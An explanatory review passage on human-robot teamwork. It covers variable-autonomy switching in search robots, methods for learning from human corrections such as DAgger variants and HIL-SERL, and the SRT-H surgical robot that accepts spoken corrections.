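Every student tried four autonomy levels. At the lowest, they ordered each step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The next level combined some of these steps into one order. At the third level, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a particular colour, and the agent chose which rooms to search. At the highest level, the student gave a single order to achieve the goal, and the agent also chose which colour to look for and when to deliver it. At every level, the agent carried out its tasks without mistakes, but it reported only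 when it had finished a task.

As autonomy rose, students gave fewer orders and found the agent less demanding to work with, but they found it harder to tell what it was doing or would do next. At the highest level of autonomy, the student and agent more often carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort because the team needed different ones. The agent also blocked the student's way into rooms far more often. Students lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, by dropping them in a corridor or delivering them in the wrong order, but five of those losses came at the highest level.

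Teams were fastest on average at the level where students named a colour and the agent chose the rooms. But the differences between levels were not significant, because times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical duplicated errand wasted about 30. Johnson and colleagues also report that the highest level was not the fastest for 83 per cent of students, but chance alone would give 75 per cent if the four levels were equally good. The coordination errors and the students' opinions are stronger evidence. Sixty-three per cent of students thought the team did best when they named the colour, compared with 17 per cent for the highest level.

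The agent spent much less time idle at the highest level, but this didn't make the team faster. A robot that is always busy may be doing work that a teammate would otherwise have done.

Johnson and colleagues didn't test an agent that did the whole task and shared its plans. Their results therefore show that hidden autonomy can cause problems, but not how much sharing plans would help. Even a short message such as "fetching red" might have prevented most of the duplicated work.

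### Who should change the autonomy level?

In both experiments, the autonomy level stayed the same throughout each round. During a real search, whether the operator or the software drives better can change from one minute to the next, for example when dust interferes with the robot's sensors or a radio call distracts the operator. Only the operator can change the autonomy level in human-initiated switching, only the software can in robot-initiated switching, and either can in mixed-initiative switching.

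Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues began with human-initiated switching in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework for controlling a remotely operating mobile robot* (2016). Operators guided a simulated robot through a maze and back. They could switch between steering with a joystick and clicking a point on a map for the robot to drive to on its own. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner. In another, operators also had to judge whether pairs of pictures showed the same three-dimensional object from different angles, and to give this task priority over driving.

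The 2019 study added software that could also switch control. The software compared the robot's progress towards its goal with what a path planner would predict. If progress was much too slow, the software transferred control from the operator to the robot or the other way round. It didn't do this while the robot was reversing, because a driver who backs up is often trying to get out of a tight spot. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced each switch.

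The average results of the two studies were:

| Experiment | Control method | Completion time | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, simulated robot, 23 people | Joystick only | 430 s | 48 |
| | Robot drives to chosen points | 484 s | 35 |
| | Human-initiated switching | 414 s | 41 |
| 2019, simulated robot, 16 people | Human-initiated switching (earlier data) | 419 s | 44 |
| | Robot-initiated switching | 392 s | 29 |
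| | Mixed-initiative switching | 374 s | 33 |
| 2019, real robot, 12 people | Joystick only | 366 s | 39 |
| | Human-initiated switching | 328 s | 26 |
| | Mixed-initiative switching | 350 s | 30 |

In the 2016 experiment, the option to take over from the robot saved 70 seconds compared with letting it drive throughout, but added about 6 points to the operator's workload. The option to hand over to the robot saved 16 seconds compared with using the joystick throughout and reduced collisions from 2.4 to 0.6 per run. The operator and the robot covered for each other's weak periods, which the researchers had arranged not to overlap. Switching would have helped much less if noise had affected the scanner while the operator was busy with the pictures.

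The 2019 simulation seems to favour letting the software switch, but its comparison with human-initiated switching isn't fair, because the participants had already practised the task when they tried the new methods. Chiou and colleagues reused the human-initiated data that the same 16 people had produced seven months earlier. The comparison between robot-initiated and mixed-initiative switching is fairer, because people tried both in the later experiment, in varying order. Letting the operator switch as well as the software saved 18 seconds but added to the workload.

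Under mixed initiative, operators made most of the switches themselves. The software made only 1.3 of the average 13.6 switches per run, and none for four of the 16 people. When only the software could switch, it did so about three times per run, which suggests that people often switched without needing to. Those who switched often with one method also tended to do so with the other, so personal style may have been part of the reason.

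### Fighting over the controls

The advantage of mixed initiative disappeared when Chiou and colleagues moved to a real robot in a university building. Twelve people searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for living and dead victims. As a second task, they sketched what they found on a floor plan. Human-initiated switching was significantly faster than the joystick alone. The average time with mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

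The software sometimes took control when the operator was doing something useful. Some people, for example, drove closer to a sign to read it, which took the robot away from the goal in the middle of the room. The software classified this as poor driving and switched to autonomy, so the operator switched back. Switches rose from 9 per run with human-initiated switching to 15 with mixed initiative. The assistive arm that kept pulling a fork towards the wrong place had a similar fault. In both cases, the software was working towards a goal that wasn't the person's real one.

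The software also couldn't tell why a robot had stopped making progress, because it had no information about what the operator was doing. An operator who leaves the robot standing while sketching victims on a plan would probably welcome a switch to autonomy, but one who has stopped to study a doorway would not.

Runs in which the software made more switches also took longer. This could mean that the conflicts slowed people down, or that the software intervened more often when people were already struggling. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting the operator's intent, explaining each switch, and letting the operator refuse a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre. A refusal would be guidance that takes little effort to give, and it would signal to the software that its measure of good progress was wrong.

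### Efficiency, awareness and practice

An operator who has to decide when to switch between steering a robot and monitoring it also has to keep track of the robot. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared human-initiated and robot-initiated switching in a simulated office. People alternated between steering the robot and monitoring it while doing a second task. Robot-initiated switching made them more efficient and reduced their workload more than human-initiated switching did, but it gave them worse situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date grasp of what was happening.

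People in this study rated their own situation awareness, and someone can feel well informed but still miss something important. Still, the ratings are consistent with the block-collecting experiment, where students also felt less aware as the agent did more of the work. Poor awareness may not matter while the robot copes, but it does when the robot hands control to a person who hasn't been following it. Drivers who supervise a self-steering car face the same problem. Judging by completion time alone would therefore make robot-initiated switching look better than it is in any search where the robot may suddenly need a person.

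Practice also affects these comparisons. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, a follow-up to the switching experiments, 20 people guided a simulated robot to a victim and back five times, ten using human-initiated switching and ten using mixed initiative. Both groups were faster on the fifth run than on the first, even though they had already trained for 20 to 25 minutes and passed a driving test. After about an hour and a quarter, they were still significantly slower than one of the experimenters, who knew the system well.

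Neither switching method was significantly faster. This supports the suspicion that practice explained part of mixed initiative's advantage in the earlier simulation. The methods may still differ in speed, because a study with ten people in each group can easily miss a moderate difference.

The mixed-initiative group made fewer switches by the fifth run, at least on a one-sided test, which may mean they had learned to rely on the software. They also did better at the picture task than they had before driving the robot, while the other group did not improve significantly. But the two groups did not differ significantly from each other on that task either. An hour-long experiment may mostly measure how quickly people learn a method, while professional operators would care more about how well it works after weeks of use.

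### Replacing orders with priorities

Stating a priority becomes more useful as the number of robots grows. Waypoint control in the treasure game took four actions per drone, so redirecting ten drones would take 40, while shading an area to mark it as a priority would still take three. The priority also remains useful if the operator is busy for the next minute, whereas a route may soon lead the drone to the wrong place. Nearly all the players surveyed by Popović and colleagues preferred shading areas to the other ways of giving instructions.

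But operators can't use shading to make a particular drone wait at a door, or check one room before another. They may still need direct orders for such cases. The experiments don't show how well people would combine the two kinds of instruction, because each round allowed only one.

How much to delegate depends on whether the person needs to know the robot's choice. In the block-collecting task, the agent could choose its own rooms with few problems, but its choice of colour affected what the student should do next. When the agent chose a colour without reporting it, the two duplicated each other's work. In the treasure game, the player's destination mattered most, and fully autonomous drones had no way to get this information. In both cases, people did well when they gave the robot the information it needed to coordinate with them and left the rest to the software.

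This may not carry over to a real search. The drones in the treasure game always recognised a person within range, and a poor choice only lost points. In a collapsed building, a robot might pass a victim covered in dust and report the area as searched. An operator who had shaded the area on a map might then move on, while one steering the robot and watching its camera would have a chance of noticing an arm in the rubble. The operator watching the camera might also miss it, especially after hours of driving. None of these experiments included a robot that wrongly reported an area clear.

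## Robots that learn from being corrected

The search robots had fixed policies, so an operator's order changed where a robot went next but not how it behaved the following day. When a robot learns from a correction, the value of that correction includes every later mistake it prevents. An interruption that isn't worthwhile for a single attempt can therefore be worthwhile over a thousand attempts.

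In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard, using camera images. The card must line up with narrow openings at both ends. It tilts in the gripper if the arm pushes slightly too hard, and doesn't go in if the arm pushes too gently. The arm started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and ended up working without help.

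### Why copying demonstrations fails

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning. A person steers the arm through the task several times while software records the camera images and the person's actions. A neural network then learns to predict the action from the images. Because the person keeps the card close to a good path, the recordings contain few examples of a card that is tilted and 3 mm off centre. If the trained arm makes a small error that puts the card in that position, it has few examples to copy. Its next action is likely to be worse, which moves the card further from the positions in the recordings.

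Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much these errors can add up. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert encounters, the robot chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Then

expected cost for the robot ≤ expected cost for the expert + T² × ε

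With 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the last term is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. That is also the highest possible total for a 100-step task, so the bound doesn't rule out the robot failing at every step.

That is the worst case. In a milder case, the robot errs independently at each step and never gets back on course after its first error, so every step from then on adds 1 to the loss. It will make at least one error in 63 per cent of attempts, and its average loss will be 37. If each error spoiled only its own step, the average loss would be 1.

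Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot first learns from demonstrations as before. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the action they would have taken. The software adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy, and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can also choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't waste time in situations that a better one would never reach. The new bound is

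expected cost for the robot ≤ expected cost for the expert + u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the robot reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake in about 5 extra steps, u is about 5 and the middle term is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5. If a mistake can break the card and ruin the whole attempt, u may be close to 100, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

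The guarantee applies to the best policy from many rounds of training, with unlimited attempts in each round and a suitable measure of error. Using 1 per cent in both formulas also favours DAgger, because its policy has to match the expert in all the odd situations that earlier policies got into, which may be harder than matching the expert on a good path.

### Who decides when to take over

People can find it difficult to provide labels for DAgger. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the expert, like the Lunar Lander pilots, needs to see their actions take effect. If control keeps switching between the person and the robot, the controls seem to lag. People then overcorrect, and the robot learns from the overcorrections.

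In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person watches the robot, takes full control when it gets into an unsafe situation, steers it back to safety, and then returns control. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a driving task in which a car had to weave between stationary cars. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions and stay on the road faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the robot was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

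It also needs someone to watch all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot ask for help instead, based on two estimates:

- **Novelty.** Several networks, each trained on a different sample of the person's actions, propose an action. The more their proposals differ, the less familiar the situation is.
- **Risk.** Another network estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current situation. The lower the chance, the higher the risk.

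The robot needs to judge both how unfamiliar a situation is and how likely it is to fail. When a memory card touches the edge of its slot, for example, the situation is familiar from every demonstration, but it is also where the arm is most likely to fail. The designer chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as in 1 per cent of steps, and the software sets the thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk so that only 1 per cent of past situations exceed each one. The robot takes back control once its own proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is low.

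Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. They averaged the numbers of takeovers and human actions over successful training attempts.

| Training method | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 24 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |
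| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy but used more than twice as many human actions per attempt as HG-DAgger. The number of human actions can't fully explain the result, because the version without novelty also used more than HG-DAgger and did worse.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the length of a takeover. Based on the averages in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if each switch takes at least as long as about 38 actions. This measure leaves out the time people spend watching the robot.

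Watching robots is a bigger problem when one person supervises several. In a study with 10 people, each supervising three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. People using ThriftyDAgger could also play a memory game between the robots' requests for help. On a real arm that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show which method is better.

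### What the robot learns from a takeover

Suppose the memory card is 2 mm too far left and the arm is already pressing down. The person takes over with a 3D mouse, lifts the card, moves it to the right and lowers it again. The recording contains both the robot's mistake and the person's correction.

HG-DAgger trains the policy only on the person's actions after they take over to correct the robot. The next policy may, for example, lift and shift a misplaced card, but it has no example that marks the robot's original approach as wrong. HG-DAgger also records how much its networks disagreed when the person took over, which helps show where the trained policy is likely to be unreliable. ThriftyDAgger keeps the robot's own actions too, but uses them to estimate risk, not to choose better actions.

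Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, uses reinforcement learning, so it can learn from the mistake as well as the recovery. Before training the policy, the researchers collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. They train a classifier on these examples, and it rewards the robot only when the card is in the slot.

HIL-SERL keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's own actions in another, and adds human takeovers to both. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store, so a few minutes of human actions can have as much influence as much longer practice by the robot. A network estimates how likely each action is to lead to a reward, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. If the arm finds a faster way to recover than the person's, it can use that instead.

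### Corrections and practice

The person took over for long stretches at first, then for shorter ones to fix specific errors, and eventually not at all. After an hour and a half of training with HIL-SERL, the arm inserted the memory card in all 100 test attempts. A policy trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of training attempts and a similar number of takeovers, succeeded 29 times. The HIL-SERL arm was also faster, taking 4.8 seconds compared with 8.3.

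Luo and colleagues report a perfect success rate on all 12 of their individual tasks, while the imitation policies they tested for comparison averaged 49.7 per cent. A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt around pulleys took six. These times include robot movements, planned stops and computation, so people operated the controls for only part of the training, but someone had to supervise throughout.

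Two of the tasks help to separate the effect of corrections from that of practice:

| Task | Corrections without reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning without corrections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 41% | 0% | 100% |

The version without corrections had 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number, so extra demonstrations didn't make up for the missing corrections. On the dashboard task, reinforcement learning raised success by 59 percentage points when the robot already had corrections but produced no gain without them, most likely because the robot rarely or never completed the task alone and so had few or no rewards to learn from. When the task was to flip an object in a pan, however, the robot reached 100 per cent success without any corrections.

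Luo and colleagues also plotted where the arm went while learning to insert the card. Over time, its positions formed a funnel leading to the slot, while with HG-DAgger they remained more spread out. Practice had taught the arm to return to a good path from nearby positions, where the demonstrations gave it few examples to copy.

### Practice on longer tasks

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar mixture to longer tasks, such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Their robot uses a vision-language-action model, the type of network behind Assistron and SAPS. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

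For each task, the robot first learns from more demonstrations. It then attempts the task repeatedly, and in some attempts a person can take over. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. The software uses these predictions to label each action as good or bad, depending on how much it helped, but automatically labels human corrections as good. The robot's model trains on the good and bad actions with their labels, and when it works alone, the software prompts it for good ones.

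| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without corrections | 50% more items folded per hour, over 90% success |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 without corrections | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | Twice as many boxes per hour, about 90% success at folding and labelling |

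The gains on the two folding tasks came from practice alone, although people still labelled attempts as successes or failures. On the box task the robot had both practice and corrections, so the results don't separate their effects. If no box attempt ran longer than the 10-minute limit used in the tests, each round's 360 supervised attempts took at most 60 hours.

The complete method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it practised, on both the espresso task and a harder laundry task with more varied clothes. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues argue that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to perfect the robot's speed, because a person taking over disrupts the task and even experts are inconsistent.

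Other researchers have looked for better ways to use each takeover. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes one system that learns how to recover during long tasks and another that uses takeovers to steer a vision-language-action model away from unwanted movements. According to the paper, such methods are limited because they learn each task as a whole rather than in stages and don't explicitly handle changes in what the cameras see.

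Comparisons between these systems also have to separate what the robot can do alone from what it does with human help. Luo and colleagues note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstated how good its policy was, because people kept rescuing the robot. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trains a robot arm on five real tasks, starting with 20 demonstrations for each, and tracks success without help, the amount of human intervention and the efficiency of the movements.

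### How the robot's competence affects feedback

The methods so far treat a person's correction as a judgement about the action alone. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues found that whether people gave positive or negative feedback also depended on how the learner was behaving at the time. They built a learning method called COACH around this finding. It treats feedback as a measure of advantage:

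advantage = value of the action − value expected from the current policy

Suppose inserting a card crookedly but without damage is worth 6 points. If the robot's usual attempts are worth 3, a crooked card is 3 points better than expected, and a person may praise it. Once the robot's usual attempts are worth 9, the same result is 3 points worse than expected, and the person may correct it. If software stored both responses as fixed scores, they would contradict each other, and the old praise could slow the robot's improvement.

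Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how a robot's competence affects people's physical corrections. Sixty people each watched an arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes, and could push it towards the right hole if they thought it was heading for the wrong one. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time for half the people and 75 per cent for the rest. Some people saw it take direct paths, others saw exaggerated movements that made its target clear early ("legible" motion), and others saw misleading movements. They all believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script.

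| Result | Arm with 25% success | Arm with 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining when people intervened, direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining when people intervened, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the better arm and so correct it later and less often than necessary, but the opposite happened. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Workload may also have contributed, since the poor arm needed 48 corrections and the better one only 16. Legible motion made no significant difference to how accurately people judged when to intervene, though each combination of competence and motion was tested with only 10 people.

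Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. The rates in the table imply that about 26 per cent of the poor arm's uncorrected attempts would have been failures, compared with about 1 per cent for the better arm. The absence of a correction would therefore be much weaker evidence of success for the poor arm. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite from their reported failure rates for uncorrected attempts, 4.1 per cent for the poor arm and 7.1 per cent for the better one, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of their results.

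### What the timing of a correction reveals

The timing of a correction may also show what a person wants. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. The researchers turned each correction into two kinds of preference. The first is based on how people correct the robot, and assumes that they prefer the corrected path to the one it was about to take. The second uses the timing, and assumes that people find the robot's behaviour worse and worse until they intervene.

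Wang and Fitzgerald trained a network to assign values that fit each kind of preference. How people corrected the arm was more useful for inferring their goal, while the timing of their corrections was more useful for predicting when they would step in. In early comparisons, these predictions were off by an average of 0.94 seconds using timing and 1.18 seconds using the corrected path. Combining the two worked about as well on each task as the better one alone, including for people whose corrections the network hadn't seen during training.

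This could help a robot slow down or ask for guidance before someone has to grab it. But every recording in the analysis ended in a correction, so the network learned to predict how soon a correction would come, not whether there would be one. Wang and Fitzgerald also excluded corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path, where many late interventions would happen. They haven't yet used the values to train a robot's behaviour.

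### Do corrections teach more as they become rarer?

Each correction plausibly becomes more informative as the robot improves. Early on, a person may correct mistakes that a few more attempts would have fixed anyway. Later corrections address mistakes that remain after a lot of training. Kelly and colleagues use only the last quarter of takeovers to set their threshold for unreliable situations, because the policy was then closest to its final form.

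A simple calculation supports part of this idea. If a correction has probability p, the robot gains log₂(1/p) bits of information when it happens. That is 1 bit when people correct half of all attempts, and 4.3 bits when they correct one in 20. But the robot learns very little from each of the other 19 attempts. The average information per attempt falls from 1 bit to about 0.29, and the person has to watch ten times as many attempts for each correction. The calculation covers only whether a correction happened, not what the person showed the robot.

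Rare corrections may also be less reliable. The rates in Wang and colleagues' study imply that about 23 per cent of corrections to the better arm were unnecessary, compared with less than 1 per cent for the poor arm. An unnecessary correction still shows the robot the right hole, so it does less harm than a missed correction, but it isn't good evidence that the robot was about to fail.

A robot may also receive fewer corrections because its supervisor has stopped paying attention, even though it makes just as many mistakes. And once the robot is usually right, even a very informative correction improves its performance less, as with the question about the cups.

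None of these studies tests the idea directly. Researchers could test it by training copies of the same policy on equal numbers of early and late corrections and comparing the improvement. The evidence so far suggests that late corrections are more relevant to the finished policy if someone is watching carefully, but not that they produce larger gains.

### When corrections teach the wrong lesson

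When a person takes over late, the robot may learn to repair mistakes but not to avoid them. If the person waits until the memory card is jammed, a robot trained with HG-DAgger learns how to free a jammed card. If the card is already broken, the person can't demonstrate a recovery for the robot to copy. Reinforcement learning can trace a failure back to the earlier movement that caused it, but it needs enough attempts with different outcomes to do so.

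Inconsistent teachers cause a different problem. In the earlier jug example, one person might always steer the arm to the left and another to the right. A policy that learns the average of their actions would hit the jug. Some networks can represent both routes without averaging them. Luo and colleagues trained one on 200 demonstrations of the memory card task, and it succeeded only 27 per cent of the time, so inconsistency was probably not the main difficulty there. Inconsistency matters more when the training method treats every human action as correct. Physical Intelligence labels every correction as good when training its model, including clumsy ones, whereas HIL-SERL evaluates human actions by their results.

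Some errors go unnoticed by both the robot and the person. Networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, in which case a robot that asks for help when they disagree won't ask. Automatic rewards don't fully solve this. Luo and colleagues' success classifiers were generally more than 95 per cent accurate, but a classifier that mistakes a failure for a success rewards the robot for failing. The researchers sometimes collected extra examples to correct such errors.

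A robot can also learn to rely on human intervention. Suppose that the arm recovers from a tilted card 20 per cent of the time by itself, but a person steps in 70 per cent of the time and always succeeds. A tilted card then leads to success in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76 per cent of attempts. If the software doesn't distinguish the person's successes from the arm's, it will greatly overestimate the arm's own chances and give it little incentive to keep the card straight.

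Luo and colleagues warn about a version of this in which people keep making long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. The robot then overestimates the value of its situation, and its learning can become unstable. They found that the policy improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Counting every takeover as a failure by the robot would also cause problems, because it would punish a competent robot when a strict supervisor interrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

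## A surgical robot that takes spoken corrections

In the previous section, people corrected robots by taking the controls or pushing the arm. A surgeon can correct SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) by telling it to "move the left arm a bit to the left". In 2025, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that SRT-H had carried out part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body.

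To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. SRT-H does only this stage. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube, cuts between the clips, and repeats this on the other tube. The researchers also count each return to the starting position as a task, which makes 17 tasks.

### Turning a phrase into a movement

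SRT-H controls a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons normally steer from a console. In SRT-H, a high-level policy chooses an instruction in words, and a low-level policy turns that instruction and the camera images into movement. According to *SRT-H* (2025), the team's project page, the high-level policy produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that marks whether a correction is needed. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise.

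Suppose the clip applier overshoots the duct, as it did in one of the team's videos. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes what happens next. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. If it detects the overshoot, it sets the flag to true and chooses a phrase, perhaps "move the right gripper closer to me". A small language model converts the phrase into numbers that change how the low-level policy processes its images, so the same view of the duct leads to a different movement than it would if the instruction were to place a clip. The low-level policy generates about two seconds of motion, which brings the clip applier back. When the high-level policy no longer detects an error, it sets the flag to false, and the low-level policy returns to placing the clip.

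A person can replace the high-level policy by giving spoken commands, such as "grab the gallbladder head" (The Robot Report, *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal*, 2025, carrying the university's announcement). Spoken corrections can also improve the high-level policy. The team fine-tuned it with a version of DAgger, a method in which an expert labels situations the robot has got into. Here the label is a phrase, so the expert doesn't have to demonstrate the movement.

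### Teaching the robot to recover

Both layers learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim et al., 2026) describes the recordings, which come from 34 pig organs and total about 20 hours. They contain about 13,188 demonstrations of tasks done properly and 5,155 recoveries, most only a few seconds long. For a recovery, the demonstrator deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then completed the task, which gave the robot examples of situations that ordinary demonstrations rarely include.

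Hansen and colleagues report that the recordings the robot learned from were made by two research assistants without a clinical background, trained by a surgical resident, although the university's announcement said that it learned from videos of surgeons. One of the assistants recorded 31 of the 34 organs. To use each organ many times, they practised with clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They made a real clip or cut only in the last repetition of each task.

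Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to predict the robot's small mistakes and add them to the training data by hand. The robot's ability to recover therefore depends partly on how well the team predicted those mistakes.

### Eight operations without a correction from a person

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that weren't in its training data. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science, and nobody intervened. Each operation took about five minutes, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* (2025). The robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, work that a surgical nurse would normally do.

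In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, than the surgeon did, but was nearly 41 per cent slower. Krieger said the team had run it slowly so that people could step in. A comparison with one surgeon is too little evidence to support the university's claim that the robot had the expertise of a skilled human surgeon.

With eight successes out of eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 63 to 100 per cent. A long procedure needs very reliable steps. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 84 per cent of the time. For the sequence to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each task would have to succeed about 99.94 per cent of the time. Self-correction makes this more achievable, because a missed grasp can then delay the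 operation without making it fail.

The high-level policy's flag that a correction was needed was right 95 per cent of the time, but the corrective phrase it chose, from 18 kinds of motion, was right only 70 per cent of the time. The policy makes a decision every three seconds, or about 100 in a five-minute operation. If the flag was as accurate in the operations as in this measurement, it was wrong about five times in each. Every operation succeeded, so those errors must have been harmless or the robot must have recovered from them. On a living patient, three seconds of movement in the wrong direction could do more damage.

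The results also don't show how much a surgeon's spoken corrections are worth, because nobody gave any during the eight operations. The corrective phrases passed between two parts of the software. To measure the value of a surgeon's corrections, researchers could start many attempts from the same errors, let a surgeon choose the phrase in half of them, and compare the results. The high-level policy is 70 per cent accurate, so a surgeon could improve on many of its choices.

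### When a phrase isn't enough

A choice among 18 motions contains at most log₂(18) ≈ 4.2 bits of information. The low-level policy has to supply everything else, including the path, speed and angle of the instrument. A short phrase can therefore redirect a complicated movement, but only if the low-level policy has already learned that movement.

Suppose the gallbladder tears and the surgeon says "clear the bile away". SRT-H has no suction tool and has never learned to use one. The low-level network can still convert the phrase into numbers and produce a movement from them, so unless the software rejects unfamiliar phrases, the arm may do something unrelated. The instruction is then useless or even harmful, although the surgeon is right about what the operation needs. An instruction to stitch could fail in the same way. *SutureBot* (2025), which proposes a test for suturing robots, describes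 SRT-H's tasks as notably less dexterous than suturing.

Sometimes the surgeon can break a correction into phrases the robot knows. "Line up with the duct" might become "move the right arm to the left" and then "move it closer to me". If the robot can't carry out any useful phrase, the surgeon has to stop it, take control and finish by hand, as Krieger described to Science Friday. The surgeon therefore has to be close to the console, know where both instruments are, and still be able to do the task.

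### How expectations change instructions

A person needs to know what the robot can do in order to choose a useful phrase. Scalise, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication*, studied how people's instructions change with their beliefs about the robot's abilities. People looked at pictures of cups on a table and wrote instructions for a robot called HERB, which had to put every cup on a tray using one arm.

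In a preliminary study with nine people, most began with general goals such as "Place all cups in the tray". One person listed every step but became vaguer after getting bored. The researchers then explained that HERB has to search for paths its arm can follow and struggles when few are free. After that, people wrote long instructions that specified an exact order for the cups.

Specifying an order for the cups helps because HERB's planner has to find one in which the arm can reach every cup. The number of possible orders grows from six with three cups to 5,040 with seven. The planner found a plan much faster when Scalise and colleagues gave it people's orderings, but a general goal didn't help.

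The first main experiment had 50 online participants and scenes with up to seven objects. Once people knew HERB's limits, they switched almost entirely to exact orders and reported more mental effort. The researchers then told them that HERB could also understand partial orders, such as moving one group of cups before another. People used partial orders more often after that, and these saved much of the planning time while taking less mental effort than exact orders.

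In the second experiment, 50 other people were given scenes with 24 objects. This time many kept giving general or partial instructions even after learning HERB's limits. When the researchers described the kinds of instruction they wanted, exact instructions became more common, but still half as common as in the simpler scenes. Mental effort stayed high, and people became less satisfied with their instructions.

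A surgeon could have the same difficulty. One who expects SRT-H to understand the whole operation may say "be careful near the artery", while one who knows its 18 corrective motions will name an arm and a direction. The robot can use the second instruction more easily, but a surgeon who has to give ten in a row might find it easier to steer by hand. This is a guess from a very different task, since participants in the cup study never watched a robot carry out their instructions and had no patient waiting.

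### Robots in clinical use

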